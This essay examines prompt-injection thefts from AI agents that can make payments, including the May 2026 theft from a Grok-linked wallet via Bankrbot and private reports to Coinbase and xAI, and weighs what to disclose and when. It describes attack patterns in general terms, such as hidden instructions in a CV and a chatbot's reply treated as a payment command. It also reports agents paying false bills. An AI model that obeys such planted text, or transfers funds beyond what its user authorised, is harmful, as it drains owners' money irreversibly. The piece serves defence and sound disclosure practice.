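# Disclosing prompt-injection attacks that steal money from AI agents

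## How agents come to spend money, how they are robbed, and what there is to disclose

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next action, such as a web search, an email or a change to a file, and ordinary software carries it out. Some agents can also start payments or transfers themselves, through a crypto wallet, a payment card or a bank interface. Anyone who can put text in front of such an agent has some chance of steering its payments, and thieves have done so. People who discover these weaknesses, or who write software to detect the attacks, must then decide what to publish, when, and to whom, a question security researchers have argued over for decades. Publication warns the owners of other agents but may also teach other thieves.

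### From a request to a transfer

Suppose a user asks an agent for the weather in New York, and the forecast comes from a company that charges for each lookup. *Pay for services with x402*, a developer guide from the blockchain network Base, works through this example. Three pieces of software connect the request to the payment. The wallet holds the cryptographic key that signs transfers of the user's money. The toolkit is a package of functions that a developer installs so the model can find and buy paid services. The payment protocol defines the messages that buyer and seller exchange. In this example it is x402, named after "402 Payment Required", a status code that has been part of the web's HTTP standard since the 1990s.

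The agent sends the forecast service an ordinary web request. The reply contains a price, the token for payment and the network to use. The wallet signs a payment for that amount, and the agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached. The service verifies the payment through an intermediary, settles it on the blockchain and returns the forecast, all within seconds. Buyer and seller need no account with each other, and Base notes that there is "No human approval needed" at the payment step.

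The model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, scans that text for function calls, which are written in a set format that names a function and gives details such as a recipient and an amount, and then runs them. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) describes this division and adds that agents typically send all such calls through one shared point in the harness. A payment is only text until it passes that point, and then it runs with full access to the user's wallet unless an authorization check stops it. This check is ordinary code outside the model that might, for example, refuse any payment above a cap or to an unlisted merchant.

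Card payments by agents work on the same principle. Visa connected its network to ChatGPT in June 2026. In an example from Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, a customer asks for wireless headphones under $150, and the chatbot finds a pair and buys it (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*). Users can set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Forestell expects most purchases to wait for the user's approval at first. After a thousand approvals, he suggested, the agent may ask whether to stop checking, so users may well switch off this safeguard themselves.

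In November OpenAI added its own wallet, at first for Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that agents pay without access to the actual card details and that every purchase goes through a security check. Hiding the card number protects it from theft but doesn't stop an agent from using a valid means of payment to buy from a thief, so preventing such purchases depends on the security check.

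### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. In the direct form, the attacker writes to the model, for instance in a chat window or in a public message to an agent that answers strangers. In the indirect form, the text sits in material the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or the output of another program, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. In May 2026, prompt injection led to a theft from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

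In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which explains the weakness using the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows that line as an instruction, even though it is part of the document under review. An attacker could use the same method to get a payment from a shopping agent by hiding an instruction in a product page.

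David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote the piece because colleagues kept comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never treats the visitor's entry as a command. A language model has no such separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page all reach it as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that models process, and it predicts the next token from everything so far. David C therefore concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

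Defenders can still make attacks rarer and less costly. Researchers train models to put their instructions ahead of any text in the data that looks like an instruction. They also mark outside text as data and build detectors for attacks. David C sees all of these methods as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. He is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword a message in endless ways. Cyber security agencies from five countries took a similar view of filters in May 2026. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies, says that controls on an agent's inputs can "partially mitigate" common risks.

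David C bases this argument on how the models work, and hedges it. The argument rules out a guarantee that a model will resist such text, but it doesn't establish how often current models follow it, and that rate could become low. Even a low rate may still be too high for an agent with a wallet, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker could gain direct use of every tool the agent has, and to limit the tools accordingly. If the agent has a wallet, the attacker could at worst take the whole balance, or as much as the owner's cap allows.

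Owners may also be slow to notice a theft. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company whose procurement agent has broad access to its financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action they record. If real attacks happen this way, a public warning is useful even to companies that believe they haven't been attacked.

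### Honest mistakes, dishonest sellers and lost money

Agents also lose money without being attacked. In February 2026, an agent named Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger tokens worth about $450,000 after a restart wiped its memory of what the wallet already held. Its creator, pashpashpash, ruled out prompt injection in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* and attributed the loss to the agent's own error.

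Between error and injection lies ordinary sharp practice. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. When a seller asked for a second payment for data that the agent had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests put to it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Nobody had overridden the user's instructions here. The agents received a false bill and failed to look at their own receipts. (Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway through which the models ran; the budgets were tiny, and each model had one scored run per task.)

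A report of a memory fault helps people repair it and gives a thief little to copy, whereas a report of an injection describes an attack that someone else can attempt. False billing falls somewhere in between, although a defender who reads about it can immediately check past receipts.

The loss from a successful attack depends on the payment method. A blockchain transfer is final once it settles, so the victim can ask for the money back, but a thief will not return it. Chen and colleagues write that, for purchases of data, revising the answer afterwards "leaves the transfer in place".

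A card payment passes through institutions that can reverse it. Visa handles fraud detection, chargebacks (forced refunds through the card network) and refunds for agents' purchases, Axios reports, and OpenAI keeps existing card protections in its wallet for eligible disputes. But these rules developed around human buyers. Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that Visa would keep asking whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He acknowledged that the answer might change if both had acted properly and "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". An injected agent fits that description fairly well, at least when the merchant is honest. Visa's response is to collect more data about each agent purchase, which should help settle such disputes but does not determine who bears the loss.

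Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. A customer who pays a small subscription and loses a large balance would therefore recover very little of it from the company that supplies the agent.

Irreversible payments therefore make publishing at the wrong time more harmful. If details of an attack appear before a fix, card users may recover some of the resulting losses, but wallet owners probably will not. Irreversible payments make silence equally more harmful, because any owner who isn't warned could lose money permanently.

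### What a discoverer can publish

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, use "flaw" for any conditions or behaviours of an AI system that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone has come to harm. An "incident" is a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. A person who finds either has five different things to publish, and debates about disclosure often run them together:

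- Notice that a flaw exists, which names the affected product and the kind of loss and leaves out the method.
- An attack pattern, which describes in general terms how a class of attack works. "A CV can contain hidden text addressed to the model that scores it" is a pattern.
- A working attack text, meaning the exact words that succeeded against a particular system.
- Detection logic, which consists of the rules, thresholds or trained classifier by which a defender recognises an attack.
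- Indicators, the concrete traces of a known attack, such as a web address, a wallet address or a fragment of text.

A notice lets owners lower their caps or switch payments off, and gives a thief little more than a place to look. A working text is the riskiest to publish, because anyone can copy it. The risk of publishing the pattern is harder to judge. In ordinary software, it can take skilled work to turn the description of a flaw into exploit code, a program that uses the flaw. Prompt injections are largely plain language, so turning a pattern into a working text may be easier. It probably still takes some effort, since David C expects attackers to have to refine their texts, and suggests that defenders watch for the failed tool calls that result. The case for or against publishing patterns depends largely on how long that refinement takes.

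Publishing detection logic lets other defenders adopt a filter or find its faults, but it also helps an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and changes the attack until it passes. Indicators go out of date sooner than detection logic. A defender can load a list of them in minutes, but David C's objection to forbidden phrases applies to every text fragment on the list, and a thief can create a new wallet address at almost no cost.

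### When to publish, and to whom

Full disclosure means publishing a flaw to everyone at once, whether or not a fix exists. In coordinated disclosure, which some studies call limited disclosure, the discoverer tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. The embargo is the agreed period during which both sides hold back the details. Staged release gives the details to selected defenders before the public, or only to those defenders.

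A discoverer can treat each item differently. For example, they can give notice on the first day, publish the pattern when the embargo ends and never release the working text. After an incident, at least one attacker already has the method, so an embargo can only keep it from the others.

Coordination is harder when a flaw affects many AI systems at once. Longpre and colleagues found that companies that receive a report do not pass it on to others by default, so the discoverer has to approach each of them, and an embargo depends on several vendors with different schedules. They also link the difficulty of finding the right channel to a habit of posting jailbreaks (texts that get a model past its safety rules) on social media, so some full disclosure may happen because reporting privately was too much trouble.

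### Where the repair happens

A vendor that runs a hosted service can protect all its users at once by changing the software on its own servers. Bankr, an assistant that Base lists as needing no setup, is one such service. Users type a request, and the company's system finds the seller and pays.

Each developer who uses a toolkit runs a separate copy, so a corrected release protects only those who install it. The Lobstar Wilde loss began with a crash, and pashpashpash writes that the developers of OpenClaw, the agent software involved, had apparently already fixed the fault that caused the crash. Lobstar Wilde was running on an older version. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to check that outside components are up to date and to restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions, though the list helps only if someone maintains it.

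The remaining place to make a repair is the model, which its developer can retrain to resist a type of injection, though David C describes this as only partly effective. A developer who receives a report also needs to know which versions of the model it concerns and how people reach them. Claude, the example Longpre and colleagues use, comes in several versions and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products.

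Coordinated disclosure works best when a flaw can be removed for all users on a known day. The operator of a hosted service can do this. When a toolkit's developers release a fix, attackers can learn about the weakness from the new version while many users are still running the old one. Retraining a model makes an attack less likely to succeed but may never rule it out, so a vendor and a discoverer who agree to publish "after the fix" have to define that as a calendar date or a change to the code around the model.

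## The theft from a Grok-linked wallet in May 2026

On 4 May 2026 Bankrbot, the account that takes payment requests for Bankr on the social network X, sent 3 billion DebtReliefBot (DRB) tokens to a stranger. The tokens came from a wallet linked to Grok, which answers the public on X. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* puts the loss at roughly $155,000 to $200,000, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values the tokens at close to $174,000 at the time of the transfer. All dollar figures for the theft are estimates because DRB has no fixed price.

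### One agent's output as another agent's authority

Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its service, so Grok's account got one without anyone at xAI needing to open it. Bankr explained afterwards that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet", and its founder, who posts as 0xDeployer, said that the wallet had no administrator at xAI. The wallet therefore held a six-figure balance with apparently no person to set a cap or question a strange request.

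The attacker got Grok to post a reply containing a payment request, and Bankrbot carried out the request as if the wallet's owner had made it. The attacker did not need the wallet's private key. Grok turned a stranger's text into a public reply, as it normally does, and Bankrbot followed an instruction from an account it recognised. The weakness was in the connection between the two, which let a stranger who could influence Grok's replies spend money from the wallet.

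BeInCrypto and Hua et al. write that the attacker first gave the wallet a membership token that widened its permissions, while CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found such a token already there. Other developers would benefit from knowing which account is right, because a limit on permissions offers no protection if a stranger can lift it by sending the wallet a token.

0xDeployer also disclosed that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had ignored all replies from Grok, to stop injections from passing from one language model to another. The developers left this block out when they rewrote the agent. Software engineers call this a regression, because a code change brought back a problem that had already been solved. The developers added a stronger block after the theft.

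The original block may date from March 2025. *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), a machine-written entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, records that Grok had issued 17 tokens through Bankrbot and that Bankr's developers then cut off its access. The entry gives unwanted token launches as the reason, whereas 0xDeployer cites prompt injection, so these could be two separate measures. Either way, people who followed the sector had known for fourteen months that Grok's replies could trigger transactions at Bankr.

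After the theft, the attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and the attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes. About 80% of the funds later came back to Bankr. 0xDeployer said that the remaining fifth, usually estimated at $30,000 to $40,000, was a matter to discuss with the DRB community. Some reports called the unreturned money an informal bug bounty, like the rewards companies pay people who report flaws. The DRB Task Force, a group that disputed Bankr's account of events, called the case outright theft. It said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after community members had obtained the attacker's personal details.

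### Disclosure by public theft

Full disclosure and coordinated disclosure both start with someone who knows about a flaw and decides whom to tell. Nobody made that decision in this case. The transfer appeared on a public blockchain, and Bankrbot reported it on X the same day, so without any embargo, Bankr, other developers and other thieves could all learn of it at once.

But the public could learn only part of how the attack worked. Anyone could see that tokens had left the wallet and where they had gone, and a careful reader of the posts could work out the general attack pattern, but only Bankr knew why its agent had obeyed Grok that day. The attacker also deleted the message that had worked, and CryptoSlate could not review it directly. So even after a fully public theft, Bankr still had to decide whether to explain the cause, and anyone who had saved the text had to decide whether to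 republish it.

Bankr explained the cause and announced the repair at the same time. Because Bankr is a hosted service, the repair covered every user at once, so the explanation gave thieves little they could still use against it. For developers elsewhere, the explanation was probably the most useful information published about the case. A developer whose agent takes requests from public posts could check the same afternoon whether it also obeys posts by other chatbots. The developer could also write a test that fails whenever a rewrite drops a safeguard. Neither task requires the attack text, or even much knowledge of how the attacker got the request past Grok.

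The new block names only one account. Another chatbot that posts in public could be used in the same way, and a developer who copies Bankr's rule literally would protect against Grok alone. Hua and colleagues prefer to check the recipient and the amount, because the result depends on the payment "regardless of how the agent was persuaded".

Bankr also pointed owners to several settings. One stops Bankr from acting on replies on X, and owners could use it immediately. The others restrict API keys, the credentials outside programs use to access an account, for example by accepting them only from listed internet addresses. Those restrictions are sensible precautions against a stolen key, but they have no obvious bearing on a request made in a public post. All of these settings also need an attentive owner, which Grok's wallet seems to have lacked.

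Default limits suit such a wallet better. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 per day, and a button that pauses all payments. The transfer of 4 May was at least 300 times that size. Bankr had described the limits in its public developer documentation by 14 May, ten days after the theft. According to the same documentation, the system refuses a payment when it cannot work out the dollar value, which is useful for a wallet full of obscure tokens.

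CryptoSlate matched each stage of the theft with a control that would have changed the outcome. Most of these controls are familiar, such as spending limits, lists of approved recipients, and a person who confirms the payment. A less familiar one is a separate review whenever a wallet gains new powers. That review would catch the membership problem whichever account of it is correct, and developers can adopt it without knowing more about the attack.

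Security firms published analyses within days. Giskard's (2026) appeared on 7 May, and NeuralTrust's, *The Grok Morse Code Heist* (Pignati, 2026), appeared the next day. Giskard reconstructed the theft stage by stage and reported that the membership token let the agent bypass the standard transfer limits. Both analyses used the label "excessive agency", meaning that a system has more power to act than its task requires. Write-ups like these reach people who build agents but don't read cryptocurrency news, and they can be cited months later, as Hua and colleagues cited Pignati's in October.

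They also gather in one place what a thief would otherwise have to piece together from scattered posts, some of them deleted. It is hard to say how much this helps a thief, since Bankr had already closed the route and anyone watching could have seen the original posts. Still, reconstructing the attacker's wording or method of concealment does little for defenders, because attackers can always find alternatives, as David C argued about forbidden phrases. It would have been enough to describe the kind of weakness and the missing control.

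The permanent records of the case are less detailed than the news coverage. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* is based on two reports, one from the news site Dexerto and one from Giskard. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, another machine-written entry, gives two different ranges for the loss within a few lines. Both summaries describe the attack and the money but omit the block that Bankr lost in its rewrite, the detail most likely to make other developers check their own code. Defenders who search these databases will learn that attackers can steal through a chatbot, but will find little to act on.

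### Fourteen more wallets

On 19 May, fifteen days after the first theft, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets on its platform. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026) reports that the company first flagged reports of compromised wallets and halted transactions as a precaution, then identified the 14 and promised to reimburse affected users in full. The audit firm QuillAudits put the loss at $170,000 in its newsletter, *The Quill Sentinel* (2026).

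Outside experts disagreed about the cause. SlowMist, a blockchain security firm, thought the attacker had used a method similar to the one used on 4 May. Halborn, another security firm, cautioned that the cause could be wallet custody, meaning how the wallets' keys were held. QuillAudits listed Bankr among six projects that had lost funds in May to compromised keys, but offered no evidence for Bankr in particular.

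Custody involves more than one company. Bankr said it did not hold the keys to Grok's wallet, and an outside provider, Privy, creates the wallets that Bankr's users receive. None of the three security firms blames Privy. If the fault did lie in custody, however, Bankr might have needed another company's records to explain it.

Some public evidence weakly suggests that keys were stolen. Bankr told affected users to generate new seed phrases (the lists of words from which a wallet derives its keys) on clean devices, and to scan their own devices for malware. New keys wouldn't stop an agent from obeying planted text. However, Bankr may have recommended these steps as a precaution because it didn't yet know what had happened.

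The size of the loss is another clue. The 14 wallets lost $170,000, an average of about $12,000 each. According to Bankr's documentation, the default daily limit of $500 applies to every route into its service, including chat. With that limit in force, the wallets could have lost at most $7,000 in a day. Perhaps the limits weren't yet active on these wallets, or their owners had raised them. Otherwise the money must have left by a route that avoids Bankr's software, as it would if the thief held the keys. The first explanation is quite possible for such a new feature, so these figures don't settle how the thief took the money.

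Bankr does not appear to have published a final post-mortem explaining how the failure happened. This leaves other developers worse off than after the first theft. They know something went wrong at a similar company, but not whether to review how their agents handle messages or how they store their keys.

### Why the timing proves little

The second breach came twelve days after Giskard's analysis and eleven after Pignati's. A new thief may have learned the method from these articles, as someone who opposes publishing attack patterns might argue, but two events in one month are too little evidence to show this.

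The method behind the second breach is unknown. If the thief stole keys, they needed nothing from the articles about prompt injection, except perhaps the name of a company with money in its wallets. A bare notice of the first theft would have revealed that name too. If SlowMist is right that the method was similar, the thief could still have learned it from the original posts. The second thief could also have been the same as the first, or someone who had found the weakness independently before 4 May.

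The two breaches may also share a cause unrelated to publicity. A company that drops one safeguard in a rewrite may well have dropped others, which could also lead to further breaches soon after the first. Since both theories predict a second breach about equally well, its occurrence gives almost no reason to prefer either of them.

BeInCrypto, using figures from the data service DefiLlama, counted 14 separate hacks of decentralised finance protocols (programs that provide financial services on a blockchain) in May by the time of its report, or about three every four days. Even so, a second breach at Bankr so soon after the first suggests some connection, because a theft from any one company in a given fortnight is far less likely than a theft from at least one company in the industry. The dates don't show whether the connection was the publication of details, the first theft itself or Bankr's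 own weaknesses.

Bankr's logs might contain better evidence, such as whether the second attacker began probing before 4 May or used a detail that appeared only in a published analysis. The harm would still have to be weighed against any thefts that publicity prevented, for instance at other companies whose developers read about the lost block and checked their own. Prevented thefts leave no record, so a count of later attacks will make publication look worse than it was.

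### Informal bounties and the safe harbor agreement

The cryptocurrency sector has written rules for people who take money in order to save it. The Whitehat Safe Harbor Agreement comes from the Security Alliance, a security organisation in the sector; a "whitehat" is a well-meaning hacker. As Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor* explains, a project adopts the agreement in advance and so authorises strangers to rescue its funds during an attack. The Security Alliance counts 29 adopters. Its standard terms differ from the events of May on nearly every point:

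| | Safe Harbor Agreement | Theft of the DRB tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take the funds | A rescuer who did not start the attack | The attacker took them |
| Permission | From the project, in advance | None |
| Return | Within 72 hours, to an official recovery address | About 80%, after the attacker had sold the tokens |
| Reward | 10% of the recovered assets, up to $1 million | About 20%, in dispute |
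| Who sets the reward | The project, before any attack | Discussion after the event |

Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor for Whitehats* also tells rescuers to contact the project within six hours of securing the funds and to pass any identity checks the project requires. In return, the project gives up its right to take legal action over the rescue. Adopters can vary the terms. Lido, a service for earning returns on the cryptocurrency Ether, raises the cap to $2 million and pays rescuers after they return all the funds, instead of letting them deduct the reward themselves.

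By these standards, the DRB Task Force has the stronger argument. The agreement excludes anyone who started the attack, however much they return, and a reward that the taker keeps has little in common with one that the owner promised beforehand. A victim who cannot reverse the transfer may still reasonably prefer recovering 80% today to suing someone in another country. But other thieves learn from the settlement that they may be able to steal first, negotiate afterwards and keep twice the standard reward. Setting the reward in advance lets honest rescuers know what to expect without giving thieves an agreed share to ask for.

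The agreement would rarely help with a theft like the one on 4 May, because a single transfer settles within seconds and leaves nothing to rescue. The Security Alliance says in its guidance that anyone with enough time to build an attack has enough time to call its emergency line instead. A rescuer might have had a better chance with a breach that spread across 14 wallets, if it took long enough.

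The agreement also does not protect people who find a weakness before anyone has used it. *Adopt The SEAL Safe Harbor Agreement*, the text by which the Ethereum Name Service joined, excludes routine security testing and bug reports. It allows intervention only when an attack is too urgent for the usual disclosure procedures. If someone had noticed in April that Bankrbot was answering Grok again, these rules would not have protected them for moving the tokens to prove it, even if they had returned every token the same day. They would have had to write to Bankr privately and wait for a reply.

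## Two private reports to vendors: Coinbase AgentKit and Grok

In 2026, two discoverers each reported an attack privately to a company and waited for a reply. One told Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, that agents made with its AgentKit toolkit could transfer money without anyone confirming the payment. The other told xAI that a web page could make Grok give away its user's private data. Coinbase paid the discoverer for the report, while xAI hardly answered. Both discoverers eventually published their findings, and neither company had announced a fix by then.

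### Coinbase pays a bounty

AgentKit connects a language model to a crypto wallet. On 24 February 2026, thirteen days after Coinbase launched a wallet service for agents, a pseudonymous researcher called x402warden reported that injected text could trigger transfers with no built-in confirmation step. The report went through HackerOne, a platform that handles bug reports for companies. Most of what is known about what happened next comes from x402warden's own account, *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection* (2026). Coinbase validated the finding, rated its severity medium and paid $2,000. x402warden disputed the rating and published on 11 April, 46 days after reporting.

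The evidence consisted of small transfers on a test network, where tokens have no market value. x402warden typed the payment order directly to the agent, so the test showed that the software would carry out a transfer without confirmation, but not that text planted in a web page could override a real user's instructions. Such an override is still plausible. Snyk's *coinbase-agentkit* (2026), a security firm's audit of a third-party add-on for AgentKit, found that the add-on let agents read social media posts and gave them direct access to money. Snyk rated each risk medium.

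Coinbase does not appear to have commented publicly. Coinbase's *Changelog* (2026), its list of product updates for developers, has no entry for AgentKit between February and June. On 24 March, four weeks after the report, the company added caps and lists of permitted recipients to its embedded wallets, a different product, and that entry does not mention a report. On publication day, x402warden said a CVE number was pending. No entry for this flaw seems to have followed in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws that many companies' scanning tools use. A developer who relied on such a tool would probably have received no warning.

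The payment doesn't show that Coinbase fixed anything. Under its bounty rules, a report closes automatically after payment, which "does not necessarily mean the bug has been remediated". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, those three companies also paid for reports of injections against their agents without issuing public notices.

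The rules also tell researchers to request permission before publishing. x402warden reports that the response window expired without objection and does not mention explicit consent.

### Seventy-eight days with xAI

The Grok report concerned data rather than money. Adversa AI, which sells security software for agents, found that text on a web page could make Grok send an attacker the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation. The user only had to ask for a summary of the page and saw no warning. As with a blockchain transfer, the victim can't undo the leak.

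According to Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), Adversa reported the flaw to xAI and its bounty programme on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no specifics or timetable. Adversa followed up on 4 and 10 August and got no response. The attack still worked on 19 August. Adversa published the next day, 78 days after its report, but withheld the working attack texts. xAI does not appear to have announced a fix since.

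xAI had received reports of this kind before. In December 2024 the programmer Simon Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, passed on an account by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had spent several weeks answering xAI's questions about similar data leaks. xAI closed all of those reports as "Informational", a label that usually means no fix will follow, and Rehberger then published.

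Rehberger has had this experience with other vendors too. Willison notes in *The Summer of Johann* that an "alarming number" of the flaws Rehberger reported in 2025 were still open after 90 or 120 days, when the details came out. So xAI's silence may reflect how the industry treats injection reports as much as anything specific to xAI.

### What each company could repair

Coinbase could have changed AgentKit's code, default settings and quick-start guide, though existing users would have had to install the new release. Requiring a person to confirm every payment would have defeated much of the purpose of letting an agent pay. Payment caps and lists of permitted recipients would have been easier to accept, because an agent could still buy things by itself within those limits.

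xAI had the simpler task in one respect, since Grok is a hosted service and its users have nothing to install. Adversa argues that the repair belongs in the harness and does not require a better model. Its proposals include holding outbound actions for approval and keeping material from strangers away from an agent's tools. Adversa sells a product that does some of this, but the advice agrees with David C's, and he has nothing to sell.

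Adversa also found that a related attack got Google's Gemini to produce text that its safety rules forbid. Adversa didn't report this to Google, because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. The attack's success rate still fell sharply between June and August, but Adversa can't say whether Google changed its filters, its model or both.

### Who decided how serious it was

Coinbase sets awards at its "sole discretion". It judges severity by impact and exploitability, which includes how much access an attacker needs. A medium rating pays $2,000, a high one $15,000 and a critical one $50,000. x402warden wanted a higher rating because agents with the same weakness might also be able to run commands on other computers. Coinbase may have chosen medium because the published test covers only transfers and its "attacker" could already send messages to the agent.

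On the other hand, Coinbase's critical tier for open-source code covers serious flaws that are easy to exploit and affect common configurations. x402warden had used a setup modelled on Coinbase's own quick-start guide, which is probably one of the most common configurations. Both ratings seem defensible to me under the written criteria, and nobody outside Coinbase knows how the company weighed them.

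A bigger problem is that several tiers of the scale refer to monetary losses "to Coinbase", although the upper ones also mention damage to the wider ecosystem. The rules also exclude flaws in third-party applications that integrate with Coinbase. But when a toolkit fails, most of the money is lost from applications that other companies built. A medium rating might therefore describe Coinbase's own exposure fairly well but mislead a developer whose agent holds customers' funds.

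In the Grok case xAI gave no rating that Adversa mentions, so there was nothing to dispute.

### What publication added

x402warden's article was apparently the first public notice to developers using AgentKit. It named the product and the missing control, which was enough for a developer to lower a wallet's balance or add a confirmation step that day. Thieves learned less from it, because AgentKit's code is public and anyone who built an agent with it could see that transfers went through without confirmation. The 46 days of silence had therefore hidden little from a competent attacker. Grok's weakness was much harder to notice from outside, so the private period probably protected users, at least until it became clear that xAI wasn't using the time.

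x402warden's article also printed the attack text and code, and a comparison shows that neither was necessary. The researcher published another version under the same date, x402warden's *Prompt Injection in Agentic Payment Frameworks* (2026), with no attack text, no code and no vendor's name. The argument survives intact. It explains that certain toolkits let a model start transfers with no confirmation, and recommends approval for payments, lists of permitted actions and safer defaults. It even adds advice that the other version lacks, such as keeping logs of every function call. However, an AgentKit user could read it without realising that it concerned AgentKit. The most useful article would have kept the product's name and left out the text and code.

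Working attack text was useful in the private reports. Coinbase tells researchers that reports with a clear proof of concept are more likely to be found valid, and a vendor needs to be able to reproduce the fault and test a repair. These are reasons to send the text to the vendor, but not to publish it.

Adversa made its point without publishing the working texts. But it did publish a detailed description of the technique and a video while Grok was still vulnerable, which gave skilled readers a head start on reproducing the attack. Adversa said it wanted to help defenders detect attempts. However, it recommends raising an alert on a suspicious sequence of actions rather than on any particular text, and a developer can build such an alert from a fairly general description. Grok's users needed only a warning that asking Grok to read an unfamiliar page could expose the rest of the conversation.

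Other outlets then garbled both reports. CraftedSignal's *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2026), an entry in a feed of security alerts, rated the AgentKit weakness critical and listed x402warden's own article as an indicator of compromise, meaning a sign that a system may have been hacked. A company that used this listing to set its alerts would get a false alarm whenever an employee read the article. Ksenia Rudneva's *Coinbase's AgentKit Vulnerability Enables Prompt Injection Attacks; Patch Released to Mitigate Risks* told readers to install a Coinbase patch and warned of active attacks. Neither Coinbase nor x402warden mentions a patch or an attack on real users. A developer who believed this post might update AgentKit, assume the problem was fixed and leave the wallet without a cap.

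Coverage of the Grok report contained fewer errors. *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, correctly described the flaw as unpatched but listed passwords among the stolen data, which Adversa had not. Some errors of this kind are unavoidable, but a vendor notice giving the affected versions and the status of the fix would have given all these writers something to check their accounts against.

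### Whether one injection is a vulnerability

From the start, discoverers have treated prompt injection as a vulnerability to report privately. In *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the AI security company Preamble describes its confidential report to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Preamble made the report public on 22 September, when prompt injection was already in the news. More than four years later, prompt injection still has no complete fix, so an embargo can't be set to end when one is released.

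Michael Bargury, a security researcher known for demonstrating attacks on Microsoft's Copilot, thinks vendors are wrong to ask researchers to report each successful prompt injection privately. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, published on his blog, mbgsec, in April 2025, he argued that private reporting makes sense only if the vendor can then fix the problem. Blocking one text achieves little, because researchers find another, often on the same day. Worse, a vendor that calls the problem fixed gives users false confidence.

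Bargury sees an injection as a demonstration of how much risk the vendor chose to accept in exchange for a more powerful agent. An attacker who takes control of the agent can do anything it can do for its user. He thinks users should know about the vendor's choice, and that hiding the demonstrations keeps them from judging it. He supports vulnerability reports, since vendors sometimes make risky choices without realising it, but he wants those reports to address the agent's architecture. He wants individual injections shared openly and quickly, as defenders share malware samples.

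The comparison with malware is imperfect because a hash is less useful for identifying injections. Bargury notes that defenders publish a malware file's hash, a short fingerprint that lets others recognise the file without having a copy. An injection's hash stops matching as soon as an attacker changes one word. Malware writers can alter their files too, but rewording a sentence takes far less effort. To warn others usefully about an injection, a defender would have to publish its text or describe the pattern, and publishing the text brings back the risk that a hash avoids.

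Disesdi Susanna Cox, who writes a newsletter on AI security, started from the same premise in November 2025 and reached the opposite conclusion. Cox argued that since no patch exists, a published text helps attackers indefinitely, because they can vary it until it works again. Daniel Miessler (2025) quotes this argument in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* and replies that imperfect controls still reduce risk and that capable attackers can already automate the search. But the two are closer in practice than their tone suggests, because Miessler also says that the testers he knows publish only techniques or categories, not the texts that worked against real customers.

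Cox and Bargury disagree about how much a single working injection prompt matters. If attackers can write another in an afternoon, withholding it protects almost nobody, and publishing it gives defenders little beyond a vivid example. Withholding makes more sense if the first success takes weeks of skilled work. Neither writer measures the effort required, which probably differs between products and changes with each new model.

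Joseph Thacker, a bug bounty hunter, takes a middle position in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (2025). He estimates that about 95% of the time, the real flaw is what the application lets the model do after an injection, which the developer can fix. He also complains that companies close separate reports as duplicates because they are all reported as "prompt injection", even when the flaws need different fixes. He therefore advises naming a report after the unauthorised action. Under that rule, x402warden's report would have been named for transfers without confirmation, and Adversa's for sending data to outside addresses without consent.

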